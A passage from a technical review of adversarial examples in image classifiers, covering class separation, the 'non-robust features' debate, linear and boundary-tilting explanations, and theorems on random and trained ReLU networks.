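Another of their examples confirms that a gap matters more than a small volume. The inputs fill a cube in which each value lies between −1 and 1. Class 1 is spread evenly over all points whose first value is very close to zero, and class 2 over all points whose second value is very close to zero. If "very close" means within 0.005, each class fills 0.5% of the cube in any number of dimensions, so its volume is not exponentially small. A simple rule based on the first two values still has a robust accuracy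 of at least 89.5% against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.05. Theorem 2.1 does not rule this out, because these classes extend to the edge of the cube.

Pal and colleagues then generalise the example to classes that lie near low-dimensional flat surfaces. Their classifier reconstructs an input from a few training images and takes a majority vote among those images' labels. They can certify its answer over a many-sided region that extends much farther in some directions than in others. It is about 97% accurate on MNIST digits. They also used perturbations drawn only from these certified regions to attack a standard certified defence, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The defence's accuracy fell below chance at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.4, with each image scaled to length 1. Their own classifier was bound to survive these attacks, so the comparison shows that the two certificates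 cover different perturbations, but not which classifier is better overall. For CIFAR-10 they first converted the images into another network's features, and they leave open whether an attacker could fool that conversion.

Their argument that photographs are strongly localized is informal. A small perturbation of a dog photograph does not make it a photograph of a cat, so the set of clear dog images should be separated from the set of clear cat images. They add that both sets may be so complicated that finding the classifier is computationally hard, which the theorem does not rule out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check strong localization on real images, and their own 2026 measurements test only the weaker condition.

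### A class packed around one point

To show why the impossibility theorems don't rule out a robust classifier for localized data, Pal and colleagues use the setting of Shafahi's Theorem 1, the unit sphere with distance measured along the surface. They choose a point P and put all of class 1 within a distance of 0.1 from it. The density is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²(d), where d is the distance from P. This exactly offsets the larger surface area farther from P, so a random point of class 1 is equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere.

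The density of class 1 rises without limit near P, so V_c is infinite and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee at any ε. A half-space classifier, which cuts the sphere with one flat plane and gives label 1 to the side containing P, does well on these data. Pal and colleagues place the cut at the edge of class 1. An attacker who can move points by up to ε can then push a fraction ε/0.1 of class 1 across the cut, which is 10% at ε = 0.01 and all of it at ε = 0.1. Class 2 is almost safe until ε is close to a quarter of the way around the sphere, because nearly all of its points lie near the equator when P is taken as the pole.

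A cut farther from P is much more robust. In 3,072 dimensions, if the classifier gives label 1 to everything within 0.8 of P, an attack with a budget of 0.65 cannot change the label of any point in class 1 and can change the labels of only a negligible share of class 2. By contrast, if two classes each filled half of the sphere evenly, Theorem 1 would guarantee that at least 97% of a class is vulnerable at a budget of only 0.05.

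The classifier would be robust even without the infinite peak. If class 1 were spread uniformly over its small cap, its density would be finite, though still more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ times that of a uniform distribution over the sphere, and the same wide cut would work.

A high density peak can also occur in a class that is not robust. In the earlier example, two classes each fill half of the cube, and at least 98.8% of each class is vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of length 1. If 1% of one class is moved into a tiny spot, the density bound U_c becomes enormous and Theorem 2 guarantees nothing for that class. But the other 99% has hardly changed, and applying the expansion argument to that part alone shows that at least 97.8% of the class is still vulnerable.

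The highest density is a crude summary of a class, because one dense spot makes the maximum large whatever the rest of the class looks like. The smallest volume that holds most of the class is more informative, because a small dense spot has little effect on it. But that volume doesn't measure how close the other classes are.

### How far apart real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes. They call classes r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such classes, they construct a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation shorter than r.

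The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An unperturbed image of an ox is at distance 0 from the ox class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the ox class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same.

The scores in this construction change by at most 1/r per unit of distance near real images, but they can change faster elsewhere. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that a neural network can have 100% robust accuracy on separated data even if its outputs change arbitrarily fast away from the data.

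Yang and colleagues then searched each of four datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes of ImageNet photographs, here reduced to 64 × 64 pixels). The last column of the table shows the smallest distance they found after replacing the labels with random ones.

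| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Closest pair with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

All the distances for the real labels exceed 2ε. In CIFAR-10, half of the smallest distance is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. The margin is narrower in SVHN, where half of the smallest distance is about 12/255 and the budget is also 8/255.

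For the SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures, Yang and colleagues removed a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels. SVHN contained the same picture twice, once labelled "1" and once "5", and Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pictures labelled both "cat" and "dog". With these duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would have been zero. A single unusual case can therefore determine the smallest distance, just as it can determine the highest density. Strong localization handles such cases better because it allows a small share of exceptions. Xiong and colleagues found no standard way to measure separation on real datasets.

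The measurements also use only the ℓ∞ norm. Two images that differ by 0.212 in ℓ∞ differ by at least that much in ℓ2, but the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires a distance of 1. The true ℓ2 distances may well be large enough, but these figures do not establish it.

### What a sample cannot establish

The theorem about r-separated classes concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. They add that the conclusion extends to the full distribution if the dataset represents it well.

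The argument depends mostly on this assumption, because in high dimensions even classes that touch can look far apart in a sample. Suppose two classes each fill half of the 3,072-dimensional cube, and we draw 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from them. The closest test and training images with different labels would be about 0.92 apart in ℓ∞, much farther than in any of the four real datasets. If the label depends on whether one value is above or below one half, an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.46 can fool even the perfect classifier on 92% of images, although the distance between the samples would suggest robustness to perturbations of that size.

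A second problem is that separation in a sample guarantees a robust rule only for the images in that sample, and the rule may simply memorize them. Yang and colleagues used random labels to show, correctly, that real classes are farther apart than arbitrary groups of images. But with random labels, MNIST and CIFAR-10 still have smallest distances greater than 2ε. The distance-based classifier would therefore also fit those labels robustly, although no classifier could predict the random label of a new image better than chance.

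The distance-based classifier has the same limitation. It needs the distance to every possible image of a class, but a trainer has only examples. Replacing the class with its training images turns the method into the nearest-neighbour rule, which lacks the guarantee. In a similar exercise, Pal and colleagues treat the CIFAR-10 test set as if it were the whole distribution, apply Theorem 3.1 to it, and warn that the resulting guarantee holds only for those images.

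Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network was 100% accurate on ordinary images and 99.99% accurate under attack. An ordinary network design can therefore represent a robust function around all of these images. But when they adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network on the training set alone, it was about 93% accurate on attacked training images and only 44% accurate on attacked test images.

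They attribute this gap to training methods that generalise poorly. In support, they show that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrows it. With one of the other robust training methods they tried, dropout raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. However, such a gap would also appear if many test images lay close to images of other classes that the training set happened not to include.

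### Thickening a thin surface

Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous if photographs lie on a thin surface inside the cube of possible images. They reply that adding pixel noise can thicken the surface, and they note that people who attack or train classifiers often do something similar by taking a small random step before computing the perturbation.

Whether this restores a useful guarantee depends on how dense the thickened class is. In the simplest case, d of the n pixel values vary freely and the other n − d are fixed. With noise of up to ε₁ in either direction, the density bound becomes

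U_c = (1/(2ε₁))^(n−d).

With ε₁ = 8/255, that is a factor of about 16 for each fixed value. The expansion argument can offset this only if ε₂, the further budget for the perturbation itself, is large enough. For ℓ2 perturbations with ε₂ = 0.5, the bound gives no guarantee if any value is fixed. It still gives one with up to one fixed value at ε₂ = 1 and up to five at ε₂ = 2. For a larger photograph with 150,528 values, it gives a guarantee at ε₂ = 10 with up to 114 of them fixed.

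Photographs almost certainly lack far more dimensions than that. If CIFAR-10 images varied in 100 dimensions, the calculation would require ε₂ to exceed 51, while the cube's diagonal is 55.4 and two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart. Even with stronger noise, of up to a quarter of the full range in each direction, ε₂ would have to exceed 25, and the noise alone would have a typical length of 8. Real image surfaces are curved and do not line up with individual pixels, so the factor of 16 is only illustrative, but any factor well above 1 becomes enormous when compounded over thousands of missing dimensions.

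Thickening therefore does not restore the bound for realistic images. Shafahi and colleagues accept that very dense classes can be relatively safe from adversarial examples. But an empty bound is not evidence of safety. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes that a smooth generator produces the images, still applies when the images lie on a thin surface.

That theorem conflicts with the separation argument more directly. A continuous generator cannot produce classes with a complete gap between them, because gradually changing the code for an ox into the code for a traffic light also changes the image continuously from one to the other. Pal and colleagues' classifier can be robust only if these intermediate images are rare. Fawzi's theorem guarantees short perturbations only if the generator's output changes so slowly with the code that many images lie near a boundary between classes.

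## The view that networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns in the data

If natural classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, but training may fail to produce it. Ordinary training maximises only accuracy. A photograph may contain faint patterns that predict its label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard datasets contain many such patterns, that networks learn to use them, and that adversarial perturbations work by reversing them.

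On this view, a network that labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "cat" is relying on patterns that are reliable in new, unaltered photographs. The network is not malfunctioning, and its answer looks absurd only because people do not use those patterns. Networks trained only for accuracy would therefore be vulnerable whether or not a robust classifier exists.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

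Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
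- A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every image, meaning that the average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) is at least some γ > 0.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if the first average is clearly positive and the second is negative. An attacker can then make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

In a neural network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. The final layer uses weighted sums of these features to choose a class. Ordinary training does not account for whether a useful feature is robust.

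### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset in which non-robust features make high accuracy and robustness incompatible. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is a small number.

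With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can shift every weak feature from one class's distribution to the other's, which reduces the accuracy of this average to 0.1%. The same attack cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

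Tsipras and colleagues prove that high ordinary accuracy limits a classifier's robust accuracy. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The conflict comes from inputs whose first feature indicates +1 while their weak features indicate −1. On ordinary data, nearly all such inputs belong to class −1, where the first feature is wrong 5% of the time. Under attack, 95% of class +1 inputs look exactly like them. A classifier that labels a share s of these inputs −1 gains about 5s percentage points of accuracy on ordinary data and loses about 95s under attack. More training data cannot help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

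The example assumes much of what it demonstrates. The robust feature must sometimes be wrong, there must be no better robust feature, and the attacker must be allowed perturbations large enough to reverse every weak feature. If the robust feature were always right, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would exist, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed there was none. Xiong and colleagues similarly complain that most formal results in the literature rest on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Still, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between real images do not rule out this kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness, because samples from the Tsipras distribution would also look well separated.

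Non-robust features can also make a classifier vulnerable when a robust and accurate alternative exists. Ilyas and colleagues analyse pairs of classes with normally distributed features, and a two-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose the first feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first feature is almost perfectly accurate, and remains 99.9% accurate when an attacker can change each value by 0.2. But the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 16 and 250. The same attack cuts that classifier's accuracy to about 3%.

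In this setting, they prove that adversarial training leaves the learned means unchanged but increases the learned variances, as if every feature were noisier than it is. For instance, adding 0.04 to both variances would change the weights to about 10 and 2.5, so the classifier would rely mainly on the robust feature.

Real networks tend to lose accuracy as they become more robust. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 90.8% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 95.3% for a standard one. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. None of these comparisons shows that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable,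 since better training methods might reduce it.

### Training on images without the fragile patterns

To test their account on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They trained a network adversarially against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5, assuming it would use mostly robust features. To build a replacement for each training image x, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same outputs as it did for x. They gave the replacement the label of x. Any pattern left over from the starting image was unrelated to that label, so learning it would not help a new network predict the label.

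They trained a new network on the replacements in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second set of replacements using a standard network.

| Training method and images | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
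| Standard training, replacements from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, replacements from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images produced a much more robust network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, point out that this refutes any claim that a particular architecture or training algorithm causes vulnerability regardless of the dataset. However, the new network recovered less than a third of the robust network's accuracy at ε = 0.5. Part of the shortfall came from differences between the replacement images and ordinary ones. At ε = 0.25, the new network scored 62.5% on replacements built from test images, but 48.3% on the test images themselves.

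The gain is also smaller in the ℓ∞ norm. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. Their closest equivalent to the original model had 18.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original result. In ℓ∞, at half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, they report robust accuracy of only 12.4% in one case. Training on the replacement images gives some robustness, but far too little to substitute for adversarial training.

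### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for a network to learn from. They perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 so that a standard network would assign it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the image with that class. A person would see ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

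One version used random targets, and the new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The other version always used the next class in the list as the target, so every image of one class received the same wrong label, and accuracy was still 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the nine-class set of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

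The second version is more surprising, because a network that learned what the training images visibly show would assign every test image to the next class and score zero. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned to detect those quirks, which would not help it classify ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore conclude that the perturbations must contain patterns that genuinely predict the target class.

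A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. When they used a robust network to compute the perturbations, the new network matched the true labels of test images 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content. When they used the standard network instead, the new network matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time.

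The result also answers an objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh (2019, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*) with noticing that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can meet the definition, although only the useless part is fragile. An attack on such a feature would reverse only that part. The new network would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and do badly on the test set.

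A calculation for linear classifiers shows how such small perturbations can outweigh everything else in an image. Suppose the first classifier outputs the sign of w·x. The strongest ℓ2 perturbation towards a label t = ±1 is then ε·t·w/‖w‖. A simple way to train a second classifier is to multiply each altered image by its new label and add up the results, which gives

Σ t·x + N·ε·w/‖w‖

for N images. If the labels are random, the terms in the first sum mostly cancel, and its length grows only with √N. The perturbations all point the same way, so their total grows with N. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 14 from the average image in ℓ2. With 50,000 images and ε = 0.5, the first sum has a length of about 3,100 and the second term a length of 25,000. The second classifier is therefore nearly a copy of the first. Kumano and colleagues (2024) have developed theory of this kind for simple neural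 networks.

If the labels shift systematically, the images no longer cancel out, and their sum favours the wrong answer. The perturbations must then outweigh the visible content, which fits the lower accuracy in that version of the experiment.

The calculation also suggests a less dramatic interpretation, that a second network can recover much of what the first one learned, even from labels that are all wrong. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbing any images, by training a network on a completely mislabelled set that still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the second network inherits the first one's features. If the first network labels a horse "frog" because of a green background, the second can learn from that error that green suggests a frog. But they reply that inherited features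 could not classify new photographs unless they were already predictive. That seems right, but it means the experiment is evidence about the features the first network used, not about everything that could fool it.

The random-label version has a further weakness. A perturbation towards "cat" may slightly strengthen robust cat features too, and when the labels are otherwise unrelated to the images, a new network can learn from that faint signal. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such robust features. The shifted-label version avoids this problem because its robust features are strongly associated with the wrong class. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

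### What the account predicts about transfer

If two networks learn from similar data, they should come to rely on similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features for one should often fool the other. The same is true in the Tsipras example, where shifting all the weak features works against any classifier trained in the standard way on the same distribution. (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also predict shared weaknesses, but from the way networks pack many concepts into few dimensions.)

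Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction by training five architectures on shifted-label images made with one ResNet-50, a common image network. Each architecture's accuracy on the ordinary test set measured how well it could learn the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then trained the same architectures on ordinary images and attacked them with perturbations computed on the ResNet-50. As the account predicts, the architectures that had learned more from the perturbed images were also easier to fool. But five architectures is a small sample, and any general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both an architecture's test accuracy and its vulnerability to the attack.

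### Perturbations that carry no useful pattern

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper along with the authors' replies. The most direct challenge was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for perturbations that would fool one network without containing any features of the target class. His attack raised the chosen network's score for the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, confident in the right one. In symbols, it minimised

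loss(f, x + δ, target) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, true label),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten.

Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search. He also repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations.

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a new network | Accuracy after retraining, true labels | Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels |
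|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely transferred to others, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned only the visible content. Each network therefore has its own weaknesses as well as ones it shares with other networks. An attacker with full access to a network could exploit its own weaknesses even if the shared ones were gone.

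Nakkiran also built a dataset without non-robust features. Its images are either all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction for almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

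Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the faults of individual networks would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They also said that Nakkiran's perturbations strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were also useless for learning. His dataset fitted the same trend when they added it to their comparison of architectures.

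They also argue that networks trained on their shifted-label data rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% figures above. This result depends on the set-up. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with standard perturbations, the retrained network followed the visible content more often than the non-robust features, 40.4% to 23.7%.

### Whether other kinds of training use the same features

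All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the network learns from labels. Li and colleagues argue that a genuinely useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They tested three label-free methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove added noise.

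They used replacement images like those in the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, made with either a robust or a standard network. They trained a network on these images with each method, added a simple linear classifier on top, trained the classifier on the same images with their labels, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They then divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods, including supervised learning, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning but 0.141 with diffusion training.

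Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

The low ratios may partly reflect the design of the test. Images built from a standard network still look like the random photographs they started from, which are unrelated to their labels. A network could learn to describe that visible content very well and still fail, because the linear classifier on top has to predict labels that the content does not determine. The ratios show that networks trained with the other methods make little use of the faint patterns. A supervised network can still use those patterns to classify new photographs correctly, and it is vulnerable because they are useful for that task. If the results hold up, the fragile patterns are present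 in the data, and the training objective strongly affects whether a network comes to depend on them.

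## The view that networks and their training create the weakness

A network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Several explanations attribute this fragility to how the network adds up its inputs, the solutions that gradient training reaches, or how the network packs information into a limited number of dimensions. They support the claim that ordinary training produces vulnerable networks, but leave open whether another method could produce a robust one.

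### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known explanation of this kind in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results, and chooses a label from the sign of the total score. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the score changes by Σwᵢδᵢ. That sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ, so the greatest possible change is

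ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, an attacker can move the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most of them would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.017. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √n, or about 55, where n is the number of values. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation of the same size.

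Deep networks are non-linear, but they are usually built from nearly linear units. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Designers choose such units because they make networks easy to train, and Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that the same property makes networks easy to attack. Their main evidence is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around each image. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network built from nearly linear units got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network whose units respond only near a stored point got 55.4% wrong, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. When they tried to train deeper networks with enough of this non-linearity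 to resist attack, the networks could not fit the training set.

High dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile, however, because an ordinary image's score is also a sum over all n values. If the two classes differ by 0.2 in every pixel, in the direction that the weights favour, then the ordinary score grows with n as fast as the attacker's change does, and the attacker needs an ε of 0.1 whatever the image size. A linear classifier is fragile when its weights are large compared with the scores that real images receive, and the linear account does not explain why training would produce such weights.

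Tanay and Griffin argue in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary. Suppose two classes have averages of +1 and −1 on one feature, and a second feature is nearly always zero. A classifier with weights of 1 and 10 is as accurate as one with weights of 1 and 0, because the second feature almost never contributes. But the first classifier's boundary is only about 0.1 from each class average, while the second's is 1 away. This account differs from the one based on useful non-robust features because the second feature need not predict anything.

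Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, raise a different objection. If networks were nearly linear around each image, one large step would work about as well as many small ones, yet multi-step attacks are much stronger. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions, and the paper found that an image and its one-step adversarial example usually lie in different regions. A path in the adversarial direction also crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account, but that conclusion is too strong. A network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions if its slope changes little between them, and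 counting the regions does not measure that change.

The linear account also predicts transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation aimed at one should work against the others and produce the same wrong label. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the deep network's mistakes on attacked digits with those of two simpler models, a linear classifier and a network of localized units. They looked at how often each simpler model chose the deep network's label when both it and the deep network were wrong. The linear classifier did so 84.6% of the time, and the network of localized units 54.3%. The researchers acknowledge that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

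### Networks with random weights

Theorems about untrained networks show how much fragility exists before any learning. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose weight vector w points in a random direction. When the input dimension n is large, w is almost perpendicular to any given image x, so the score is small, typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√n in size. Moving the image a distance of about ‖x‖/√n along or against w, depending on the score's sign, flips that sign. For a CIFAR-10 image with a Euclidean length of about 30, this distance is about 0.54, close to the standard ℓ2 perturbation limit of 0.5.

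Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved a similar result in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* for ReLU networks of fixed depth, with normally distributed weights and each layer much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x of dimension n, a perturbation of length at most ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output in most such networks.

1. The output is then very likely to be no larger than about √(log n).
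2. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes, has at least some constant length.
3. Moving the input by a distance of order √(log n) switches off only about log n of the strongly active units in each layer, so the gradient stays long enough.
4. Following the gradient for that distance therefore pushes the output past zero.

Because the argument holds for any fixed input, it covers every distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

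*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers shrink and proved that a single gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example. The perturbation is again of order ‖x‖/√n, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The paper shows that around a typical input the gradient changes very little relative to its length, so the network behaves almost like one linear function even though the perturbation may cross many linear regions.

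The theorem by Bartlett and colleagues describes networks far wider than real ones. Its proof requires the narrowest layer, including the input, to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest. With one hidden layer the exponent is 240, so a network that takes CIFAR-10 images would need layers of more than 10²⁰⁰ units. This requirement is surely far stricter than necessary, and Montanari and Wu later removed it. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the result needs some limit on depth, because sufficiently deep random networks compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

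*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Its proof reuses the expansion argument from Shafahi's theorem on the sphere, but the randomness is in the network. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random first-layer weights, so any fixed input behaves like a random point among its rotations. If the units treat positive and negative values symmetrically, half of those rotations give a positive output and half a negative one. By the isoperimetric inequality, nearly all of the rotations then lie close to others that give the opposite sign.

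For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that a perturbation of about 20% of the image's length flips the sign of the output. Such a perturbation has a length of roughly 6, which is twelve times the standard budget. For convolutional networks, the relevant dimension is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three, so the bound exceeds the length of the image. The theorem is more informative about layers deep inside a network, which may have hundreds of values at each position, than about pixels.

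These results apply only to networks with random weights, before any training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

### Why training can reach a fragile solution

Theorems about trained networks are more relevant, and a small example illustrates their main idea. It has m training images, half from each of two classes, all of length √n and perpendicular to one another. With n = 3,072 and m = 300, any two images are about 78 apart.

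A two-layer network can use that space by giving each training image xᵢ its own ReLU unit. The unit outputs xᵢ·x − n/2 when this is positive and zero otherwise, and the final layer adds or subtracts that output according to the image's label. No perturbation of a training image shorter than √n/2, about 28, can switch off its own unit or switch on another image's, so every training image keeps its label.

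A network with only two units can also label all 300 images correctly. One unit's weights are the sum of the images in class +1, divided by n, and the other's are the same sum for class −1. The final layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. But moving an image along the direction Σyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ, lowers one unit's output and raises the other's. Moving it a distance of √(n/m), about 3.2, is enough to flip its label.

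Gradient training, if it runs long enough, tends towards networks that reach a given score on every training image with small weights. In this example, the robust network needs about 25 times as much total squared weight as the fragile one, even excluding its units' thresholds. This tendency towards small weights helps explain why networks generalise, but here it favours the fragile network.

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs of length √n. Every such network that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for the smallest weights has adversarial perturbations of order √(n/m), where m is the number of training points with the minimum score. Yet other networks of the same kind withstand perturbations of order √n.

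In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei and colleagues replace the single points with k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. They prove that ordinary training then produces a network that classifies new examples accurately, even with many more weights than training examples, but is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of order √(n/k). They also prove that a robust network exists for the same data.

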